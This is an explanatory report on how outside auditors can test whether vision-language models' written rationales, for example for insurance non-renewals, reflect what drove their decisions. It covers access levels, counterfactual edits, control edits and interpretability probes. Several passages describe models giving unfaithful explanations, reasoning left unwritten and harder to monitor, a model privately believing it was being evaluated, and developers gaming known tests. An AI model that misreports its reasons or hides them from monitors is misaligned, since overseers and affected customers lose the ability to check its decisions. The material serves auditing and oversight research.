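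The second account may well be true. But the company that ran the system had given customers two quite different explanations of it within days, and they had no way to tell which was right. An examiner could have asked for the flagged claims and the software's record of why it flagged each one. If the second account was right, the face in every flagged claim should have matched a face in another claim.

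## What an outside auditor can establish at each level of access

An examiner who obtained Lemonade's flagged claims and the software's reason for flagging each one would have had a record of past answers and explanations. An outside auditor with more access could also run the model on inputs she chose, see the probability it gave each possible answer, or examine its internal computations. Each level of access would let her answer a different question about the explanation "missing shingles".

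| Access | What the auditor can find out | What she still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A file of past cases | Whether the model made the same recommendation for other roofs with missing shingles | That something else in those photographs caused it |
| Free querying | Whether the recommendation changes when she edits the shingles | An influence she didn't think to test |
| Output probabilities | Whether the shingles made non-renewal more likely, even if the answer stays the same | An influence she didn't think to test |
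| The model's internals | Whether the model registers the date stamp, and whether altering that part of the computation changes the recommendation | That she has misread the internals |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as querying a model, grey-box access as a partial view of its internals, such as probabilities, and white-box access as a full view. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use this material at any level of access. If she learned that most of the date-stamped photographs in the training data showed rejected homes, she would know to test whether date stamps affect the model's answers.

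Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit's results properly requires knowing what access the auditors had. A statement that "an independent auditor found no problem with the explanations" means very little if the auditor only read a file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further by proposing a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for assessments of the leading AI companies.

### A file of past answers and explanations

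In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out mathematically how many past cases an auditor needs if she receives randomly drawn cases, the model's answer to each and an explanation of each. She can't choose the cases or run the model. She could be a regulator or represent a group of customers who have pooled their letters.

They treat the explanation of a case $x$ as a region $R_x$ of similar cases and a simple rule $g_x$ that predicts the model's answers within that region. "Missing shingles" might become the rule "non-renewal" for the region "asphalt roofs with at least ten missing shingles". If the explanation is any good, the rule should usually match what the model does there. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where it doesn't:

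$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x') \mid x'\in R_x\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $E$ is the method that produces the explanations and $\mu$ is the distribution of cases. If the file holds 200 such roofs and the model recommended renewal for 30 of them, the estimated local loss is 0.15.

If the region contains only the customer's own roof, the rule is impossible to contradict and tells her nothing. A region containing every roof would make the simple rule a replacement for the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality, $\lambda$, as the smallest share of all cases that any explanation's region contains. Despite the name, a more local explanation has a lower $\lambda$.

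The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable local loss and estimates what share of explanations reach it. (An average loss would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.) She also sets two tolerances, $\epsilon_1$ for how sharply she applies the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ for the error in her final estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that splits the file in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs at most this many cases:

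$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

Suppose each region contains at least one case in 100, so $\lambda=0.01$, and the auditor sets $\gamma=\epsilon_1=0.1$. She then has to distinguish a local loss of 0.10 from one of 0.09 or 0.11. To measure a rate to within 0.01, she needs about $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, cases in the region. If only one case in 100 falls there, she needs about a million in total. The term with $\epsilon_2$ adds only 100 cases at a tolerance of 0.1.

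A large insurer may well have photos of a million roofs on file, but a group of customers won't. The auditor needs fewer cases if they look only for gross errors. With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\epsilon_1=0.5$, the same formula gives about 10,000.

A cleverer method might also need fewer, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there is a limit. For any method of analysing the file, some model and set of explanations will defeat it at least a third of the time if the number of cases $n$ is no more than

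$$\frac{c_0}{m}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1-c_1 m}$$

where $m$ is the larger of the two tolerances, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, this grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. The intuition is simple: an auditor can't test a rule about a region without seeing other cases from that region, and they turn up at a rate of $\lambda$.

However, $\lambda$ can be tiny. In one of their examples, every case lies on one of three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. An explanation is a ball around a case on the outer sphere, with a straight boundary separating the two answers inside it. If the ball is large, the spheres curve so much inside it that a straight boundary is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases there. If the boundary is wrong less often, the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$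 of all cases. With 20 dimensions, that is one case in 1.16 billion, so the auditor would need more than a billion random cases to expect even one inside the ball. Each extra dimension triples that number. The constants in the theorem could put the proven minimum well below $1/\lambda$.

A colour photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels has three million values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of photographs to behave similarly to the spheres, because you could learn almost nothing about the model's answer to one picture from the heat map for another. They haven't proved this, and they are more hopeful about tables with few columns. A file might therefore be enough to audit explanations from a simple credit scorecard, but far from enough for the roof model.

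These theorems don't apply directly to a VLM's written rationales. They concern models that choose between two answers, and a rationale such as "missing shingles" doesn't specify the region of inputs it covers. The auditor would have to decide whether it covers a roof with one missing shingle, or a tiled roof, and the insurer could dispute her decision. The lower bound also describes the worst case, so a particular model could be much easier to audit.

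Even a perfect result would not establish what caused the recommendations. Suppose the insurer sends a contractor to photograph the roofs it already suspects are damaged, and the contractor's camera stamps the date on every picture. The rule "missing shingles, so non-renewal" could then match every recommendation in the file even if the model relied only on the stamp. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make the general point that a low local loss is necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting an explanation.

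A file is more useful for finding false explanations than for confirming true ones. A handful of renewed customers with as many missing shingles may be enough to cast doubt on a letter that blames missing shingles for a nonrenewal. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also mention earlier work that checks whether cases with identical explanations received identical predictions. If the model wrote "missing shingles, otherwise sound" about two roofs and recommended renewing only one, something it didn't mention, possibly just chance, must have made the difference.

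### Free querying

An auditor who can run the model can create a similar roof by editing the photograph, instead of waiting for one to appear in the file, so the theorems about random cases no longer limit her.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this kind of access should be the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. It points out that an auditor can easily have a model judge the same job application a thousand times with one detail altered, which she can't ask of a human recruiter.

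The same work says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the system in use. The insurer's software may shrink photographs or add instructions before passing a query to the model, and a test on the vendor's public website would miss both. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) points out that an auditor cannot tell from the answers if a company is using an entirely different model to respond to her queries. It suggests having a trusted third party hold the model, and cryptographic proofs may eventually offer another solution.

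### Are explanations redundant once the auditor can query?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an examiner with this much access should ignore the explanations. A lender's interests oppose those of an applicant it has refused, so it has no incentive to give him an explanation that would help him challenge the refusal. Providers can produce misleading explanations, so someone has to check them. But even the most basic check, whether an explanation relates to the model at all, requires running the model. An examiner who can do that could look for discrimination directly, without using the explanations, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses.

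Bordt and colleagues do not think that even full access to the code and training data would make the explanations reliable, because they deny that a complicated model has a single correct explanation for each answer. In a credit dataset with 20 features, they used a common type of opaque model and found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. They also trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. A standard explanation method produced results for the two that were hard to tell apart.

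An examiner who suspects that a lender's model penalises certain neighbourhoods should show the model the same van in different streets and compare the results. She should not rely on the refusal letters to reveal discrimination.

Explanations can make an audit much faster. Yadav and colleagues study an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's postcode. Without explanations, she can query the model on random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the answer in 1 percent of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding one where the answer changes.

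For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, a single query with a counterfactual explanation is enough. The explanation must give the nearest input $x'$ that would have received a different answer. The shortest route across a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change from $x$ to $x'$ is proportional to the model's weights $w$:

$$x'-x \propto w$$

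If the nearest approved application has a higher income and lower debt but the same postcode, the postcode has zero weight in the model.

Explanations also helped with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The explanation was the path that a case took through the tree. On credit-default data, with a tree up to 15 questions deep, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. On forest-cover data, she needed two instead of nine. But an explanation that gives a region where the answer stays the same may, in the worst case, give the auditor no information beyond the answer itself.

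One query won't reveal everything that affects the roof model, because a VLM is not a linear classifier. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the company is truthful, which Bordt and colleagues doubt. If the company might be lying, the auditor has to verify its explanations, which can take more work than the explanations save. Suppose a lender claims that its model gives the same answer to a certain share of applicants in a region. Checking that share to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 18,400 samples by the bound that Yadav and colleagues use. The 300 random pairs would be a better use of the auditor's time, and Yadav and colleagues recommend testing without explanations when the company is likely to lie.

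Counterfactual explanations are easier to check. Yadav and colleagues note that the auditor can query the proposed alternative and see whether the answer changes, although confirming that no closer alternative exists can be hard. In the roof example, the auditor can test the claim "the model would have recommended renewal if no shingles had been missing" with one edited photograph, or a few if the model's answers vary. Even if the claim turns out to be false, it has helped her choose which of many possible edits to try first.

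More importantly, the lender owes the applicant an explanation, apart from any use an examiner makes of it. A model could treat every group equally and still produce refusal letters that cite rust when the van's surroundings led to the refusal. Testing the decisions alone would not reveal this error. Under Regulation B, an inaccurate reason is itself a violation.

A decision can have several acceptable explanations and still have many wrong ones. Explanations can therefore be tested even though, as Bordt and colleagues could object, the law requires a single correct explanation and none exists. If restoring the rusty panels never changes the model's output, alone or in combination with other edits, the rust wasn't a principal reason on any sensible definition. An examiner can reject a letter that cites the rust as one without deciding which of the remaining explanations is best. She should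 test explanations when someone is entitled to a true one, but when she is looking for discrimination she should test the decisions directly.

### What queries can't rule out

Casper and colleagues emphasise that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If none of the 300 pairs produces a different answer, for example, the auditor can be fairly confident that the feature matters in less than 1 percent of such pairs, but she can't conclude that it never matters. An insurer with 200,000 customers could still have up to 2,000 whose recommendations depend on it.

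The results also depend on which features of the photographs the auditor thinks to edit. If she edits only shingles, moss and gutters, she will learn nothing about date stamps. A developer who knows the tests in advance could change the model's behaviour on those inputs without fixing the underlying problem, so the auditor should keep at least some of her photographs secret until she runs the tests.

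Casper and colleagues add that black-box methods for producing explanations often fail to identify causes reliably. That criticism applies less to an auditor who edits one feature and reruns the model, because she is intervening on a possible cause, as the definitions of necessity and sufficiency require. If the edit changes nothing else, she learns whether that feature affected the answer, but not how the model got from the feature to the answer.

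### Output probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token before it writes one. An auditor who sees only the written answer loses most of this information. In the invented case of the roof with two defects, the model might behave like this:

| Photograph | Probability of "non-renewal" | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | Non-renewal |
| Shingles repaired | 90% | Non-renewal |
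| Ridge repaired | 91% | Non-renewal |
| Both repaired | 8% | Renewal |

The probabilities suggest that each defect mattered, but an auditor who saw only the written answers to the single repairs might conclude that neither did. Without access to the probabilities, she could run each photograph many times and count the answers. She would need about 190 runs each of the original and the edited photograph for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 97 and 90 percent. This method would fail if the software always picks the most likely token, because the answers would not vary.

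Probabilities also make it easier to search for what influences an answer. The auditor can tell whether an edit has brought the model closer to changing its answer, and try more edits of the same kind if it has. Casper and colleagues list searches guided by probabilities among the techniques that need more than black-box access.

The auditor has to be careful with models that write a chain of thought first, since that text is part of the input to the answer. If the model has already written "this roof is in poor condition", the probability of non-renewal may be close to 100 percent whatever the photograph shows. The probability from one run therefore depends on that run's reasoning text, so she should average over many runs. If repairing one defect in the photograph doesn't change the probability, that isn't conclusive either, because another defect may be enough on its own to keep the model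 almost certain.

### The model's internals

With full access, the auditor can look at the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a photograph. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. If she could only query the chatbot, her only evidence against this would be conversations in which it didn't adapt. With the activations, she could train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to detect from them whether the user had revealed a political view. If no probe could do this, she would have stronger evidence that the chatbot wasn't adapting to those views.

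She could also probe for the date stamp. If no probe can tell from the later activations whether a photograph has a stamp, the stamp probably isn't affecting the recommendation, though a better probe might have found it. If a probe succeeds, she has learned only that the activations encode the stamp. The model may not use that information, just as it may encode the colour of the front door without using it. To find out whether the stamp matters, she would have to alter the activations that represent it, much as she would edit the photograph, and see whether the recommendation changes.

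An auditor with full access to a VLM should expect evidence about particular questions, not a complete account of why it wrote "non-renewal". Two interpretability teams have moved away from seeking such complete accounts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

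Access to internals is becoming more valuable because newer models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An insurer that upgrades its model could get more accurate recommendations but chains of thought that include less of the reasoning behind them, which would make its records of those chains weaker evidence.

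*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. The method trains two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. Anthropic used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

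Such a description of the roof model might mention "date stamp", but it is also fluent text about what a model is doing, so it raises the same problem as the rationale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. An outside auditor should do the same, preferably by removing the stamp from the photograph and rerunning the model.

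The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many methods for monitoring AI systems are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Reading a model's internals is one of these methods, so a finding that rests only on it is open to challenge. Queries alone can support a finding that an edit changed the answer, and internal evidence is most helpful for suggesting which edit to try.

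### Access without publication

Companies worry that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. A developer can let auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the model's weights, or give them a mock version for preparing tests and then run those tests on the real model. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. These precautions are unnecessary for a model that anyone can download, such as Qwen3-VL, unless the vendor has modified it.

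These arrangements solve the problem of access but not of publication. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has faced both problems at Anthropic, in its work on the risks of automating AI research. An auditor of explanations could face them too.

Private access can improve an outside review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report using non-public material and found that the company's summary of a survey had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. In November, after seeing a private version of a later report and extensive other data, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

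The evidence behind such conclusions may stay private. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

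An auditor of the roof model should therefore agree with the vendor in advance on what she may publish and what she may show the customer. If she finds from the model's activations that the date stamp influences its recommendation, the vendor may insist on keeping the details secret, and the customer would have to take the finding on trust. Two photographs that differ only in the stamp, with the recommendation for each, would reveal much less about how the vendor built its model, and the customer could look at them directly and use them to contest the decision.

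## Testing a written rationale by changing the image

An auditor who can run the roof model can treat "missing shingles" as a claim about how the model will behave. If the missing shingles led to the recommendation, editing the photograph to restore them should usually change the recommendation. Ding and colleagues automated this test in 2025 and called it explanation-driven counterfactual testing, because a counterfactual image shows the same scene with one feature changed. The auditor only has to query the model and doesn't need its weights or output probabilities.

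### The procedure

For the roof model, the test has five steps:

1. The auditor gives the model the photograph and the question, records the answer, and asks for a reason in the same conversation.
2. A second language model lists the visual features that the rationale cites.
3. An image-editing model changes one of those features and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.
4. The auditor puts the original question to the model again with the edited photograph, and asks for a reason again.
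5. Another language model, acting as judge, compares the new answer and explanation with the edit and scores each of them 0 or 1.

Step 4 should take place in a new conversation. Otherwise the input includes the first answer and explanation, and the model may repeat them. The auditor should also use the insurer's wording when asking for the reason, because a different request could produce a different rationale. Ding and colleagues, for example, asked for "the most important visual feature".

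The answer gets a 1 if it is logically consistent with the edit (the prediction change score, PCS). The explanation gets a 1 if it reflects the edit, for example by no longer citing a feature that has gone (the concept consistency score, NCC). For a rationale that cites $k$ features, the overall counterfactual consistency score is

$$\text{CCS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{PCS}_i\times\text{NCC}_i$$

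Suppose the roof model's rationale is "missing shingles, heavy moss and a sagging gutter", and the auditor makes three edits, each to the original photograph:

| Edit | New answer | New explanation | PCS | NCC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles restored | Renewal | "The shingles are intact" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moss removed | Non-renewal | "Missing shingles and a sagging gutter" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
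| Gutter straightened | Renewal | "Acceptable, despite a sagging gutter" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is $(1+0+0)/3$, or about 0.33. The multiplication has to come before the averaging. Each column of scores averages two-thirds, so multiplying the averages would give 0.44, which would credit the model for a right answer on one feature and a right explanation on another.

In one of Ding and colleagues' real examples, a model identified a sport as rugby and cited the oval ball. When they replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and its new explanation still described the ball as oval, so it scored 0.

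### What the models scored

Ding and colleagues chose 120 image-question pairs from OK-VQA, a collection of everyday photographs with questions that require some general knowledge to answer. They edited only one feature in each photograph, so a model's overall score is the share of photographs on which it passed both parts of the test.

| Model | Answer score | Explanation score | Overall score |
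|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

Even the best model failed about a third of the time, but the scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro originally picked out the features, wrote the editing instructions and scored the results. When Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-235B for those steps instead, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555. That drop of 0.119 is slightly larger than the 0.115 gap between the first and second models in the table. Using a different image editor changed the score by at most 0.03.

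It isn't clear why the score fell. Qwen3-235B may have been a stricter judge or chosen harder edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have favoured a model from its own family. Ding and colleagues made the swap for only one of the five models, so the ranking might have stayed the same if they had made it for all of them and every score had fallen together. An auditor can't treat 0.674 as a property of the model alone, and if a regulator set a pass mark of 0.6, the choice of judge could decide whether a model passed.

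A team including some of the same researchers published a larger version of the test in September 2026, in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026). It used 300 image-question pairs, adding driving scenes and questions about where objects are. The team tested six models, several of them newer, and made up to two edits per photograph. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60. GLM-4.6V scored 0.57, and the other four scored between 0.44 and 0.51. These scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones, because the photographs and the scoring rule changed.

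Changing the judge mattered less this time. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2, with the same editor, lowered the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.60 to 0.54. Five runs of the whole test on that model averaged 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models is weak evidence that one is better. Models stronger than these six are now available, but an auditor can't assume that they would do better or worse, so she has to test the system the insurer uses.

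The models generally did better on answers than on explanations. On the first edit, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.62 for its answers and 0.46 for its explanations, which suggests that it sometimes changed its answer correctly but still cited the feature that was no longer in the image. Moll, Graf and colleagues similarly found that a model's accuracy on chest X-rays was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations (*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, 2026).

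### Edits that change too much or look wrong

The test assumes that the edit changed only the cited feature. One sample instruction in the 2025 prompts violates this assumption by turning a male firefighter into a woman and also replacing the fire hose with a cello. If the model then gave a different occupation, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The 2026 prompts keep the firefighter and replace only the hose.

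The 2026 version also checks each edit automatically. Software outlines the object to be changed, then compares the original and edited photographs inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10 percent of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30 percent of those outside it have changed. Ding and colleagues allow one retry and leave out edits that fail again. Two people checked 128 edits, and one agreed with the software on 90 percent of them and the other on 95 percent.

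A limit of 30 percent is far too high for an audit of the roof model. A date stamp might cover 1 percent of the photograph, so the editor could erase it while restoring the shingles and still pass. If the recommendation then changed, the auditor would attribute the change to the shingles when removing the stamp had caused it. She can prevent this by copying the repaired patch from the edited photograph into the original, which leaves every pixel outside the patch unchanged.

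An unrealistic edit can mislead the auditor in the other direction. If the restored shingles look smeared, the model may treat the smear as damage and still recommend non-renewal, and she would wrongly conclude that the missing shingles had no effect. If the insurer has photographs of the same roof before and after a repair, they are the best check, though the light and angle may differ. Otherwise she can repeat the test with a second editor and ask a roof inspector whether the shingles look sound, without saying which photographs she has edited.

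The auditor should reject bad image edits before she sees the model's answers to them. If she waits, she may find more faults in the edits that gave results she didn't expect.

### Control edits

A recommendation may change after an edit to the image because the model reacts to almost any edit. A control edit tests for this by making a comparable change to something the rationale doesn't cite. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this check can make.

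They asked small VLMs whether an image would persuade people to follow advice such as "Make coffee at home", and why. An image editor then weakened the evidence that the rationale cited. Instead of waiting for the answer to change, Lee and colleagues measured whether the model had become less confident in it. With $I$ for the original image, $I'$ for the edited one, $m$ for the message and $\hat{y}$ for the original answer, the change is

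$$\Delta=\log P(\hat{y}\mid I,m)-\log P(\hat{y}\mid I',m)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that confidence fell. This happened in 66.7 percent of cases, averaged over four models, each of which Lee and colleagues set up in three ways. But confidence also fell after 46.1 percent of random edits, and after 49.1 percent of visible edits meant not to change how persuasive the image was. Almost any edit will move the probability a little, and about half the time it will move down. The evidence that the cited features mattered is therefore the extra 18 to 21 percentage points, which is much weaker than if the full 66.7 percent counted.

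Some of the edits also failed. People compared 180 pairs of original and edited images and reached a majority verdict on 175. In 74.9 percent of those, they judged that the edit had shifted the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction. The failed edits probably made some rationales look less faithful than they were.

For the roof model, a good control would be to repaint the front door, using the same editor and changing an area of about the same size. If restoring the shingles reverses the recommendation in 12 of 20 photographs and repainting the door reverses it in only one, the shingles clearly matter. The auditor has learned very little about shingles if repainting the door reverses it in ten. She should also pass each photograph through the editor without asking for any change, because the processing alone can alter a picture. Finally, she should run each original photograph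 through the model several times to see how much the answers vary.

Lee and colleagues also found that training a model to write better descriptions can weaken the link between its rationale and its answer. They trained the small models on rationales written by larger ones. After training, the image supported 79.3 percent of rationales on average, up from 61.5 percent, but editing the cited evidence lowered the models' confidence in 65.7 percent of cases, down from 75.1 percent. One explanation they suggest is that the trained models cited more details, including some that had little effect on the answer. A vendor that trained its model this way could truthfully advertise more accurate explanations even if they revealed less about what drove the answers.

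### When another feature is enough

The moss in the roof example scored 0 because the recommendation stayed the same without it. Under the 2025 instructions, the judge must treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency. This is unfair if the missing shingles and the gutter are enough for non-renewal without the moss.

The 2026 version accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence still supports it and the new explanation no longer relies on the evidence that was removed. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the headlights are removed, the model should still answer "car" but stop citing them. Under this rule the moss scores 1, and the roof model's total doubles from one-third to two-thirds, although the model wrote the same thing.

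The new rule is fairer, but it can pass a rationale that is completely false. Suppose the roof model relies only on the date stamp. The auditor restores the shingles in the image, and the model still recommends non-renewal, now citing the moss and the gutter. The judge gives the explanation full marks because both defects are still visible and it no longer mentions shingles. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their rule checks whether the edited scene supports the answer, and they treat a pass as showing only that the test found no inconsistency.

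As with the two-defect roof, changing features together largely solves the problem. The auditor should edit a single photograph to repair the shingles, the moss and the gutter. If the model still recommends non-renewal, its recommendation didn't depend only on the features it cited. If it gives a new reason, such as worn flashing, she can repair that too. If the model cites another defect after every repair, its recommendation is probably based on something else.

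The 2026 test does part of this, because it makes its second edit on top of the first. But the order of the edits can determine which feature seems to be the cause. On the two-defect roof, repairing the shingles first leaves the recommendation unchanged, and then repairing the ridge reverses it, so the ridge seems to be the cause. Repairing the ridge first makes the shingles seem to be the cause instead. An auditor who uses a sequence of edits should therefore run it in both orders.

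### Consistency is not causation

*On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations*, the *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations* abstract from Heidelberg University, makes a broader objection.

It argues that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, which is weak evidence of how the model works inside. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) takes up the same concern for VLMs and examines whether they use the image and the text differently when they explain an answer than when they give it.

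The objection applies more to the explanation score than to the change in recommendation. If a clean edit to the shingles reverses the recommendation and the control edits don't, then the shingles affected the recommendation, regardless of any judge's assessment. The explanation score is weaker evidence because it is based on a new explanation of the edited photograph, not the original explanation in the customer's file. A model that describes pictures accurately will score well even if its descriptions have nothing to do with its answers.

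The judge can also introduce errors, because its instructions describe the edit in words and tell it to apply the changes to its "mental image" of the scene. If the editor failed to restore the shingles, the judge could penalize the model for correctly reporting that they were missing.

The auditor doesn't need a judge to score the roof model's answers, because there are only two possible recommendations and she can see whether the edit changed the one the model gave. She should report that result separately from the explanation score, which does need a judge, and have people check the judge by scoring a sample of the explanations. In the 2026 test, two people agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edits, and the automated scores matched theirs 86 and 88 percent of the time. This supports the judge's consistency scores, but the people were also scoring consistency, so their agreement isn't evidence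 about what caused the model's answers.

Other judges have agreed with people much less. Lee and colleagues first used GPT-5 to decide whether an image supported a rationale. Its agreement with people was only 0.145, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, it accepted "security personnel" as a description of people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. Clearer instructions, five worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, raised the agreement to 0.418, which is still only moderate.

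### Removing whole objects

In *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, Süss (2026) removes whole objects from images instead of altering the features that a rationale cites. Süss adapts two tests first developed for text, in which researchers change part of the input and check whether the explanation mentions the part that affected the answer. The second test also uses the size of the shift in the model's probabilities, so an edit can count even if the answer stays the same.

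Süss tested seven models on SNLI-VE, a dataset in which a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Faithfulness scores were generally high, but some explanations were unfaithful in every round of testing.

That seems more encouraging than the scores Ding and colleagues reported, but the two tests use different images, edits and scoring rules, so comparing their results can't show which assessment is right.

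Removing an object from the image works for testing a claim such as "a tree overhangs the roof". It can't test "missing shingles", because the auditor would have to add shingles to repair the defect. It is also a poor test of "rust on the side panels", because removing the van would remove the collateral along with the rust.

Süss also found that explanations were more faithful when the model answered before explaining than when it explained first. This is a little surprising, because only an explanation that comes before the answer can help cause it. The result gives insurers a reason not to assume that having the model write its rationales first will make them faithful.

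### Charts in financial documents

Lenders and insurers also give VLMs charts, which an auditor can edit much more cleanly than photographs. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) converts a chart into its data and the code that draws it, then changes the data, redraws the chart and calculates the new correct answer. The paper tests 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 440 questions with ten altered charts each.

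Jiang and colleagues also redrew each chart with its data unchanged, as a control. On one set of charts, five GPT models answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly with the originals and 53.5 percent with the redrawn versions. The advantage disappeared when the resolution of the redrawn charts was halved, so the models had probably benefited from a sharper picture. An auditor should therefore compare an edited chart with its redrawn control, not with the original scan.

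On the same set, ChartMuseum, Jiang and colleagues looked at the questions that the commercial models had answered correctly with the original chart. When the chart's data was altered, these models gave the new correct answer 57.9 percent of the time, repeated the old answer, now wrong, 9.4 percent of the time, and gave another wrong answer 32.7 percent of the time.

When models repeated their original answers, they often repeated their original reasons too. One chart showed the ages at which people take up and give up various pastimes, and the question was which time-waster lasted longest. After the data changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered "Watching TV", and its explanation fitted the original chart better than the altered one. Another model scored each new rationale from 0 to 100 for how much it reused claims from the original. GPT-5.4's rationales averaged 89.1 when it repeated its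 original answer and 59.2 when it gave a different wrong answer. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since two rationales for the same answer will share claims. The models may have memorised published charts, but Jiang and colleagues say their results can't distinguish this from misreading or chance.

A lender's charts of an applicant's finances are unlikely to have been in the training data, so memorisation is less of a worry, but the model may still misread them. Suppose it recommends refusing a loan and writes "the account balance fell below zero in March". The auditor can raise the March figure above zero, redraw the chart and run the model again. She should fix the axis ranges first, because plotting software often rescales them, which would move every other point as well. The models performed best when the answer depended on text printed on the chart, so she should test charts with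 and without printed figures.

Checking an explanation against the chart is worth doing, even though it doesn't show what caused the answer. In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, Dahiya and Saini examined 200 chart questions and found that 87.1 percent of one model's correct answers came with claims that the chart didn't support. Further training reduced this to 35.7 percent. A lender that copied such an explanation into a refusal letter could misstate the applicant's finances even when the decision was right.

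### Tying the explanation to the cause

All these tests look for unfaithful explanations in finished models. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent them in the design of a system that recognises emotions. The system first scores a photograph of a face from 0 to 1 on each of a set of muscle movements, such as raising the cheeks. It predicts the emotion from those scores, and a small language model writes a rationale that names the movements.

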